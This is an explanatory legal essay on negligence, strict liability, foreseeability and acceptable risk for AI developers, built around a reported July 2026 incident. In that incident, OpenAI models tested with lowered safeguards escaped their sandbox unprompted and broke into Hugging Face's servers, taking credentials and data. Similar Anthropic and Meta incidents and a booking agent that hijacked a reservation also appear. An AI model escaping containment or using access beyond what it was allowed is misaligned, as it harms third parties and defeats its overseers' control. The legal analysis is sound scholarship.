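# Standards of care for AI designers and deployers, and how much risk from unintended consequences to accept

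## What a standard of care is and which harms it leaves uncovered

A standard of care is the level of caution the law requires of people whose activities may hurt others. After someone suffers harm, a judge or jury compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. The standard for artificial intelligence is still unsettled, partly because AI systems can do damage that neither their makers nor their users intended. How much of that damage a society should tolerate in return for the technology is a separate issue, more for regulators than for courts. In July 2026 an accident during a laboratory test brought both issues into public dispute.

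### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. They were looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

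The models were working as agents, taking long sequences of actions without a person approving each one. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first disclosure that the models had used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Dubach notes in an analysis of the episode that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped. The known harm is therefore exposed data, stolen credentials and the cost of the clean-up, with no reports of injury or wrecked equipment.

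It took nine days to establish whose models these were. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

On 3 August, the attorneys general of fifteen states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records and to stop tests of this type until it could show that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". They also demanded that it protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They wrote that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks", which matters legally because a defendant who was warned of a risk will find it hard to claim that the harm was unexpected.

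Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had compromised the systems of three companies during testing, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Meta has reported a similar case.

### What an injured party has to prove

Someone who wants compensation for an accident in the United States usually turns to tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which people sue for wrongs other than breaches of contract. The most common claim is negligence, which holds people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The claim succeeds only if the claimant shows that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury falls within the range of consequences for which the law holds a careless person liable.

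Duty is seldom hard to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American tort law places on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. A company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so Hugging Face would not need a contract with OpenAI to sue. The type of loss could cause more trouble, because stolen credentials and clean-up costs are not clearly physical injury or property damage. Duties concerning other kinds of harm are narrower, and many American courts refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss.

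A court applies the standard of care when it decides whether the defendant breached a duty, and it looks at precedent, expert opinion and industry customs. If the defendant broke a safety statute designed to prevent this sort of harm, the court will often treat that as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Departures from industry standards also count heavily. Few such statutes or standards yet exist for AI testing.

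A claimant in the Hugging Face case would point to the reduced safeguards and the earlier warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet against the rules. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing, but the leaders handling that response did not know the full significance of the agents' behavior. OpenAI could answer that it ran the tests in an environment designed for isolation, that it needed to lower the safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that it fixed the problems it understood. The late-May sighting looks like the most damaging fact, because it is difficult to argue that a precaution against behavior the company had already seen would have been excessive.

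To prove causation, a claimant must link the careless act to the injury. OpenAI has admitted that its models did the hacking, which removes most of the difficulty, but a claimant would still have to show that better precautions would have prevented it. Other victims will find causation harder to prove. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

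Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the responsibility, according to *When AI goes rogue*, a legal question-and-answer piece in the Independent Tribune.

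The last element, scope of liability, limits how far responsibility extends. Courts usually deny compensation for an injury that was not reasonably foreseeable, meaning that a careful person in the defendant's position would not have anticipated that kind of injury. In AI cases, there is dispute over how precisely the defendant must have been able to anticipate it. Two years before the incident, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a case close to it, in which researchers assessing a model prompt it to create a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law.

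### Liability without fault, and liability for products

A company that took all reasonable care is not liable for negligence, however bad the outcome, and the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took such care. American courts apply this rule to activities they class as abnormally dangerous, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. To classify an activity, they consider how great the risk is, how far care can reduce it, whether the activity is common in the community, and whether its value outweighs its danger.

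Testing the hacking skills of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has some of these features. Only a handful of firms do it, and the July incident suggests that ordinary care may not contain the risk. OpenAI also still possessed the research model, which helps a claimant because courts typically don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object it has sold. But courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, considers strict liability for AI makers unlikely under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes changing the rule to treat the incident as though OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face.

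Product liability is the law on harm from defective products. It mixes strict tests with tests that resemble negligence, although people often describe it as strict, and the mixture varies considerably from state to state. Whether it covers AI depends on whether software is a product. In 2024 the most common answer was no, unless the software came inside a physical object. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) calls design liability for AI "no longer hypothetical". In the European Union, a directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Hugging Face would gain little from product liability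 law, because OpenAI had never sold or released the model that did most of the damage.

### Designers and deployers

The designer of an AI system is whoever builds or trains it; statutes usually say "developer" or "manufacturer". The deployer is whoever puts it to use in a business or service. OpenAI was both in July 2026, which makes the case simpler than most. Meta has blamed its own incident on Irregular, an outside testing company whose misconfiguration gave the model internet access.

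Everyday use may also involve a user. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent reportedly broke into the booking software and took a spot that someone else had reserved. The person who lost the spot might blame the user, the business that supplied the agent or the designer of the underlying model.

### The harm that care leaves over

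However carefully a company acts, some risk of harm remains, called the residual risk. The standard of care determines which precautions the company must take and, through the choice between negligence and strict liability, who bears the harm those precautions fail to prevent. The acceptable risk is the level of residual risk at which an activity may go ahead at all.

An invented example shows how the two are connected. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 hazardous tests a year, each with a 1% chance of an escape that costs outsiders $10 million, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. Better isolation would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 0.2% per test, reducing the expected harm to $2 million. Extra monitoring would cost another $5 million and halve the remaining chance, reducing the expected harm by only $1 million more.

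If reasonable care means taking the precautions that save more than they cost, the laboratory must provide the isolation but not the monitoring. An expected $2 million of harm a year remains. The outsiders bear that harm under negligence, and the laboratory pays for it under strict liability. Even strict liability gives the laboratory no financial reason to buy the monitoring, because it would spend $5 million to avoid $1 million in damages.

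Neither rule determines whether the tests should go ahead. If each test has a 0.2% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in a year is about 18%. A regulator could accept that risk, require the monitoring regardless of cost, or prohibit the tests. A stricter limit on risk leaves less harm for courts to allocate, so it matters less who pays.

Victims also go without compensation for harm that better care would have prevented. Van der Merwe and colleagues give several reasons. Harm may be spread over so many people or jurisdictions that litigation is impractical. Some damage, such as election interference, is hard to classify as injury or loss of property. A catastrophe may cost more than the responsible company owns. They conclude that even a perfectly calibrated tort system would deter too little, and that it should complement regulation, not replace it. Victims may also choose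 not to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to.

### Why the question is live

The Trump administration has instead leaned toward relying on existing liability laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that these laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told the AI companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). President Trump has rejected new safeguards and said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force warned companies to report incidents immediately and remedy the harm.

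The administration's support for liability has limits. In a March 2026 policy framework, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). That recommendation would not obviously protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, where no outsider misused a model.

Lawyers doubt that existing law can deal with damage by rogue AI agents. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for such damage or on how careful the agents' developers must be. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue, and Ballard Spahr suggests that a company could be liable under its recklessness provision if it disabled safeguards while leaving a model connected to outside networks. But the statute also requires intent, and no court has decided how to apply that requirement when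 a program breaks in without any human intending it.

A first test may come from California. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's computer crime law. The suit relies on the new bar against blaming the AI and describes OpenAI as "both the developer and deployer", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

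State officials have moved from letters to subpoenas. Alabama's attorney general issued one in August to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general later revealed another (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Delaware's Department of Justice has since served its own, Baker reported on 2 November (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No settlement or judgment has been reported so far.

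## Deciding which harms count as foreseeable

In a negligence case, the claimant describes the accident in general terms, and the defendant describes it in detail. Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), a law article about AI agents, gives the example of a hospital that lets an agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family can say that an agent in charge of a surgical schedule might foreseeably injure a patient. The designer can say that nobody could have predicted how this agent's planning would interact with this hospital's data. Both statements are true, so the outcome depends on which description the court adopts.

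To see how both can be true, suppose the agent can fail in 10,000 independent ways, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. A careful designer wouldn't single out any one of these failures, but would plan for the chance of about 9.5% that at least one happens during the year. AI agents tend to have many possible failures, so describing the harm in detail usually favors the defendant. A description can also be too general. "Someone may get hurt" is true of almost every activity, and if that were enough to make a harm foreseeable, every accident would qualify and the test wouldn't limit liability.

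### The classic rules

Under *The Wagon Mound*, a defendant is liable in negligence only for kinds of damage that were reasonably foreseeable. In 1951 a ship called the Wagon Mound spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. It could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but that was a different kind of damage. In 1961 the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, therefore ruled that the wharf's owner could not recover for the fire.

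Owners of ships damaged in the same fire brought their own case and won in 1966. The judge found that a competent ship's engineer would have known that the oil could catch fire, though only in rare conditions. The Privy Council held that a careful person would not ignore even a small risk that was so easy to avoid. The fire was therefore foreseeable in this case but not in the first, because the courts heard different evidence about what an engineer would have known.

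In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that the manner of an accident need not be foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the vapor exploded, burning him severely. Although the explosion was unexpected, there was liability because a child playing with a paraffin lamp could foreseeably get burned.

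Under these two rules, a court must still decide which facts describe the kind of harm and which describe only how it happened. In *Doughty v Turner*, heard by the English Court of Appeal in 1964, a cover had slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash would have been foreseeable, but instead the cover reacted chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and denied compensation. That decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, where an unexpected explosion counted only as a detail of how the harm happened.

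American courts have a somewhat better tool in section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. The Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of the law, and many judges follow it though it doesn't bind them. In its illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter isn't liable for the broken toe, because the risk that made handing her the gun careless was that she might shoot someone.

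Section 29 suggests choosing the level of description by asking which precaution the defendant should have taken and what it was for. Suppose the hospital agent's designer should have required a nurse to confirm any delay to urgent surgery. That check guards against wrong rankings from any cause, so all 10,000 failures fall within the risk, including ones nobody had thought of. If the designer's only carelessness was to store patient records without encryption, the death falls outside the risk. The method works less well when the parties can't agree on which precaution was missing, as will often happen with a new technology.

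### Abungu's proposal

American courts may consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence case, at different levels of detail. The judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care. The jury considers it when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty, and again at proximate cause, the traditional name for scope of liability. At breach, the jury looks at the range of dangers the defendant created. Abungu gives the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they created the same dangers. At proximate cause, the jury looks at the particular injury, and the claim can fail if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable.

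States differ most in how they treat foreseeability at the duty stage. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it there. Most states still do, and most of those examine the claimant's particular injury or risk, according to a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi that Abungu relies on. In those states, a judge who finds the accident too strange to have been foreseeable can end the case before a jury hears it.

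Several scholars think AI makes that outcome likely. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could be expected to foresee what a system's own builders cannot. Abungu responds by asking where the unpredictability came from.

1. Engineers decide which parts of a problem to specify and which to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine specifies water and beans going in and coffee coming out, and ignores where the beans were grown. Abungu calls these decisions abstraction choices, building on work by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar.
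2. AI designers choose large neural networks, which work out their own rules from data, because these are more accurate than simpler models that people can interpret. Opacity is the price of that choice.
3. Designers also choose autonomy. In reinforcement learning they specify a reward and let the model find its own ways of earning it, so they can't say how it will act in every situation.
4. A designer who accepted unpredictability in exchange for performance should not then escape liability because of it. Courts have reasoned similarly before, shifting the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct left the claimant without evidence.
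5. Courts should therefore relax foreseeability at the duty stage, where judges set general rules and where claims can fail earliest. They should leave breach and proximate cause to detailed inquiry, so that a careful designer can still win.

The practical effect depends on the state.

| Foreseeability at the duty stage | Example states | Abungu's change | Effect in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
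| Courts presume it | Oregon | None | The claim goes ahead, as it does now |
| Courts presume a duty but may deny it on policy grounds | Iowa, Nebraska | Courts deny it only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security | The designer can't defeat the duty by citing the social value of AI in healthcare |
| Courts examine the facts of each case | New York | Courts treat as foreseeable any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction | The family need not show that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error |

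Misalignment here means behavior that conflicts with what people intended. The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. It would not help Hugging Face, which suffered no personal injury when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

Within those limits the category is very broad. It is hard to think of an injury by an agent that doesn't result from misuse, misalignment or malfunction, so in practice courts would stop using foreseeability to dismiss these cases at the duty stage. A state could reach much the same result by following Arizona and Wisconsin. Even under the proposal, a claim could still fail at proximate cause because the chain of events was unexpected. Abungu accepts this and considers the existing test fair to both sides. The hospital designer's whole defence is that the chain of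 events was unexpected. The reform would get the family to a jury, but the designer could make the same argument there.

### Weil and Herbosch

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts adopt a "capacious concept of foreseeability" when they assess proximate cause. As Abungu summarises the position, a developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. The hospital designer would lose its best remaining argument, though the family would still have to prove carelessness.

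Weil's reason is economic. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the paper, explains that training and deploying systems that are hard to predict or control creates risks for outsiders, and that companies will take too many of these risks if they don't pay for them. On this view, the designer should bear the full cost of deployment because it chose to deploy, and it matters little whether it could have built something more transparent.

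Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing law gives the right answer. Negligence requires only that a category of harm be foreseeable, and the categories are easy to name for current systems. A diagnostic tool will misread some scans, and a self-driving car will sometimes crash. Businesses that deploy an AI system also know that some of its outputs will be wrong, so a court can ask whether relying on it was an unreasonable risk, as it would with any other risky decision. Herbosch blames the contrary view on a habit of treating each new technology as a legal exception.

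Herbosch's confidence depends on AI systems having narrow jobs, and the article acknowledges that the analysis may change as agents become more general. That qualification now matters a good deal. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes today's leading models as among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised, able to write software, do research and serve customers. While a system that reads scans can do harm by misreading one, an agent with a web browser, a payment card and the ability to write code can do harm in so many ways that a list of categories would be very long or very vague.

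The three positions work better in combination. Herbosch's rule is sufficient for specialised tools. For general agents, Abungu's proposal lets the case proceed, and Weil's stops the defendant from winning just because the failure was novel. A legislature could adopt all three by providing that a defendant may not rely on the novelty of the way an AI system caused harm if the harm is of a kind that reasonable precautions would have guarded against. This wording borrows the test in section 29 and does not cover kinds of harm that nobody could have known about.

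### Whether opacity is really a choice

Critics can argue that the technology is inherently unpredictable. Large models acquire abilities that their designers did not plan, and researchers still can't fully explain how the models work. Abungu finds this argument persuasive but only a partial answer, because designers could reduce opacity considerably by choosing decision trees, rule-based systems or small neural networks instead.

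Those alternatives can't do the same work. No one knows how to build a decision tree that reads a hospital's correspondence and reorganises its operating schedule. The designer's main choice here is whether to build such an agent at all, and Abungu nearly concedes this by calling the risks of abstraction "inseparable from the benefits". The claim about autonomy is much stronger, because a designer can decide whether an agent may postpone surgery on its own or must ask a nurse first, and neither option requires a scientific breakthrough.

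The argument also holds if opacity is unavoidable. A company that releases a system knowing it can't predict the system's behavior has foreseen, in general terms, that the system may misbehave. That knowledge is enough to make precautions reasonable.

A company might answer that it has not neglected the problem, because it spends heavily on making its models interpretable. Abungu replies that designers created the problem by putting performance first, and that this research is an attempt to fix it. That reply seems too quick, since a company that spends enough on understanding its model may well have taken reasonable care. But the spending is evidence about whether the company breached its duty, and it doesn't show that the harm was unforeseeable. The company also gains little by showing that the whole industry builds models the same way, because courts have often found an industry's customs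 to be careless.

Two tort scholars, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, raise the more general objection that making people pay for harm they could not foresee won't make them more careful, because they can't guard against it. Abungu answers that courts would still consider foreseeability at the later stages, that compensating victims has value of its own, and that broad liability may encourage general precautions such as more transparent designs. The last answer is the most convincing because, although the designer can't prevent each of the 10,000 failures separately, a nurse's confirmation would catch many of them.

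### Hindsight and unlimited liability

Jurors know how the accident happened before they decide whether anyone should have seen it coming. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how such knowledge affects judgment, using the case of a city deciding whether to pay for flood protection. About three quarters of the participants who did not know the outcome thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who knew that a flood had followed judged the city's decision not to pay negligent.

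Formally, jurors must consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Abungu mentions that rule but doesn't examine how well jurors follow it. Because the proposal would send more cases to juries, this omission is a real weakness. A fixed legal category at the duty stage does remove one opportunity for hindsight bias, since the judge no longer has to guess how surprising a particular accident would have seemed beforehand. At the later stages, the best protection is probably evidence that predates the accident, such as the designer's own risk assessments, test results and warnings from staff.

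The fear of unlimited liability predates AI. Judges sometimes limit liability because it would otherwise be "enormous" or "indeterminate", as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. They call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and note that courts may declare an injury unforeseeable simply because liability seems unfair. A judge who thinks a broad duty of care would ruin an industry can therefore refuse to impose one by ruling that the harm was unforeseeable.

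Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argues that each early victory for claimants will lead lawyers to file more suits, which may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Goldman thinks it equally possible that the early victories will give claimants false hope. Abungu replies that the proposal covers only personal injury by autonomous agents and that careful designers can still win on breach or proximate cause.

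That reply would be stronger if more cases reached a verdict. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle first. A company facing an expensive trial and a sympathetic victim may pay even when it took reasonable care, so a looser test at the duty stage raises the value of weak claims as well as strong ones. But Ramakrishnan argues that having to find evidence of a developer's carelessness can reduce an injured person's settlement or deter them from suing. Neither source measures the size of these effects, so it is uncertain whether a broad duty would lead to too much liability or too little.

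### Garcia v. Character Technologies and later cases

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies proceed and also ruled on duty. Garcia had sued over the suicide of her son, Sewell, who had used the company's chatbots. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty. In Florida, people generally have no duty to prevent a suicide unless they have taken custody of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia argued that the company's control over its app was comparable, but the judge noted that she had cited no authority for this.

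The judge found a duty on broader grounds. As AI Laws explains in a commentary on the order, anyone who creates a general and foreseeable danger to others owes them a duty of care. The complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, including warnings from inside Google about the underlying technology. According to the order, releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The court did not ask whether anyone could have predicted these particular conversations or this boy's death.

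The test in the *Garcia* order is very close to what Abungu recommends, and it came from ordinary Florida law. In 1992, in a case about an underground power cable, the state's supreme court held that duty depends on whether conduct creates a general zone of risk. Courts consider the particular injury later, when they decide proximate cause. The *Garcia* order therefore shows that a court can apply a broad test to AI without inventing a new doctrine. It is weaker evidence of how New York courts would rule, because they look at the details from the start.

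The order was also preliminary. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. No jury decided whether Sewell's death was a foreseeable result of the app's design, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with four related cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, as Ramakrishnan reports.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let another chatbot case continue without addressing foreseeability, so his ruling gives no guidance on how a court should describe the harm. The suit alleges that ChatGPT played a part in a man's killing of his mother and then himself. Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it because parallel cases in state court would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reports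 that he thought the law allowed him to step aside but did not require it.

The issue arises more directly in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI is describing the harm narrowly, as this shooter's attack. Under the test in *Garcia*, the court would ask whether releasing the chatbot created a general risk that it would encourage violence. One federal trial judge's reading does not bind another, so this court could decide differently.

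Causation may be harder to prove than foreseeability in chatbot cases, and a claimant who shows that a harm was foreseeable can still lose by failing to prove that the chatbot caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, sued over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

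### How each incident affects the next case

Foreseeability depends on what a careful person would have known at the time, so more harms become foreseeable as knowledge spreads. Suppose the designer of a hospital's scheduling system persuades a court that the first death it caused was unforeseeable, and the details become public. If the same fault kills a patient at another hospital a year later, that patient's family can show that the death was foreseeable, however narrowly the designer describes it. How narrowly an accident is described then matters only for new kinds of failure.

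Warnings can make a harm foreseeable before anyone is hurt. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that misuse of AI is easier to call foreseeable when experts have warned of it and the companies have acknowledged the danger. An accident at one company also makes similar accidents more foreseeable for its competitors, because a careful designer follows what happens elsewhere in the industry. After the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026, any laboratory that tests a model's hacking skills will struggle to argue that it never expected the model to leave the test environment.

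Reports of harm from chatbots are accumulating in the same way. In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A month later Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* described a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan his murder. A court may reject these allegations, but they still put the company on notice that such things may be happening, and a careful company would investigate.

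Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on when it occurred. A court must judge OpenAI's conduct before the Florida State shooting by what the company knew or should have known by April 2025. The court cannot count complaints that came later, though a claimant harmed in late 2026 can use all of them.

The same process gives companies a reason to stay quiet, because a developer that investigates a danger and publishes the results creates evidence that the next accident was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is a serious problem because society relies on those companies to find the risks. The "should have known" part of the test helps a little, since a company can't plead ignorance of what others in its position would have discovered, but it doesn't help with a danger that only the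 company could have found. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents, which makes it harder for them to stay quiet about the harms those laws cover.

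## Spelling out what reasonable care requires

A designer who could have foreseen a harm is liable for it only if the claimant also identifies a precaution that the designer left out and a reasonably careful person would have taken. More spending would make almost any AI system somewhat safer, so the law needs a way to decide how much is enough.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test in American law comes from a case about a runaway barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour for the US government, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. Hand weighed the burden of a precaution (B) against the probability of the accident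 (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

The harbor was crowded in wartime and tugs moved barges about all day, so Hand thought it fair to expect the owner to keep someone aboard during working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice a precaution's cost is compared with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent serves 10,000 patients a year and seriously injures one of them by wrongly postponing an operation. Counting treatment, lost earnings and suffering, the injury costs $5 million. The hospital could have a nurse review every delay, which would halve the harm, and then have a surgeon check the nurse's decisions, which would halve it again. Each review costs $2 million a year. For simplicity, the hospital and the designer are one defendant in this example.

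| Precautions in place | Total yearly cost | Injuries per year | Expected harm | Harm prevented by the added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 | $5 million | |
| Nurse review | $2 million | 0.5 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Nurse and surgeon review | $4 million | 0.25 | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |

Under the formula, the defendant owes patients the nurse review, which prevents $2.5 million of harm for $2 million, but not the surgeon review, which costs the same and prevents only $1.25 million. A defendant that does everything the formula requires will still injure a patient about every two years, for an expected harm of $2.5 million a year. The choice between negligence and strict liability determines whether the patients or the defendant bear that loss.

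The result depends on judging each step separately. The two reviews together cost $4 million and prevent $3.75 million of harm, so a defendant could argue that "human review" isn't worth the money and hide the fact that the nurse review is. Claimants can also mislead by combining the reviews. If the nurse review cost only $1 million, the two together would cost $3 million, less than the harm they prevent, although the surgeon review would still cost more than it saved.

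The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to an injury. Below $4 million, the nurse review would cost more than the harm it prevents. Damages for lost earnings are lower for people who earn less, so a court that used actual damages in the formula would demand less care for poor patients than for rich ones. That is a good reason to use one standard value for everyone. Jurors seldom see the formula, because judges usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is more useful to a legislator or a company's safety team, who have to choose precautions before anyone is hurt.

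### When nobody knows the probability

Hand recognised the main weakness of the test in a 1949 opinion, where he wrote that the burden of care is the only one of the three quantities that anyone can ever measure, and that often even that is impossible. A newly released agent has no accident record, and its designer may not know whether it will injure one patient a year or ten.

An exact injury rate is often unnecessary. In the hospital example, the nurse review is worth its cost if the unreviewed agent would injure more than 0.8 patients a year, or one in 12,500. For the surgeon review, the break-even point is 1.6 a year, or one in 6,250. The parties can disagree widely about the true rate and still agree on whether it is above or below each break-even point.

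Testing can help, but rare injuries take a long time to measure. When a trial finds no injuries, the standard rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible injury rate by dividing three by the number of patients. After a trial of 3,000 patients with no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or ten injuries a year at this hospital. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 12,500, the designer would need about 37,500 patients in a row without an injury. That would take nearly four years, and the designer would probably have replaced the model by then.

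Suppose instead that, given the evidence, there is an 80% chance that the agent injures 0.2 patients a year and a 20% chance that it injures five. A designer who plans around the more likely figure will calculate that the nurse review prevents only $500,000 of harm and will skip it. The probability-weighted average is 1.16 injuries a year, which makes the review worth $2.9 million. A careful designer should use this average, because the 20% chance of five injuries accounts for most of the expected harm.

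A designer can use the same numbers to decide whether to investigate further. Without more information, its best choice is the nurse review alone, at an expected total of $4.9 million a year in precautions and injuries. If it knew the true rate, it would skip both reviews for the safe agent and use both for the dangerous one, and the expected total would fall to $2.85 million. Learning the true rate is therefore worth about $2 million a year, so reasonable care requires a study that costs less than that. A claimant who cannot prove that the agent was dangerous enough to require nurse review may still prove that the designer should have checked how dangerous it was.

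The approach doesn't work when estimates differ too widely. If experts put the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster anywhere between one in 10 million and one in 1,000, the expected yearly harm is anywhere between $1,000 and $10 million. Almost any level of spending on precautions is then defensible, so courts need another basis for their decisions.

### Industry custom and professional standards

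The usual substitute is to ask what other people in the same business do. Another case about boats limited that approach. In 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Working radio sets would have picked up the storm warnings, but most tug owners did not supply them. Hand also wrote the 1932 opinion in this case, which held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a cheap and available device.

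That principle still holds, as Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). Custom is more useful for showing carelessness. A developer can't plead ignorance of a commonly used safety technique, but the law wouldn't expect it to have adopted cutting-edge research that few others use.

Industry custom is the easiest test of reasonable care to meet formally. If no supplier of scheduling agents provides for review by a nurse, the designer of a hospital's agent can meet the custom without spending anything. The problem is worse in frontier AI, where a handful of companies make up the whole industry and each can cite the others' practices to defend its own.

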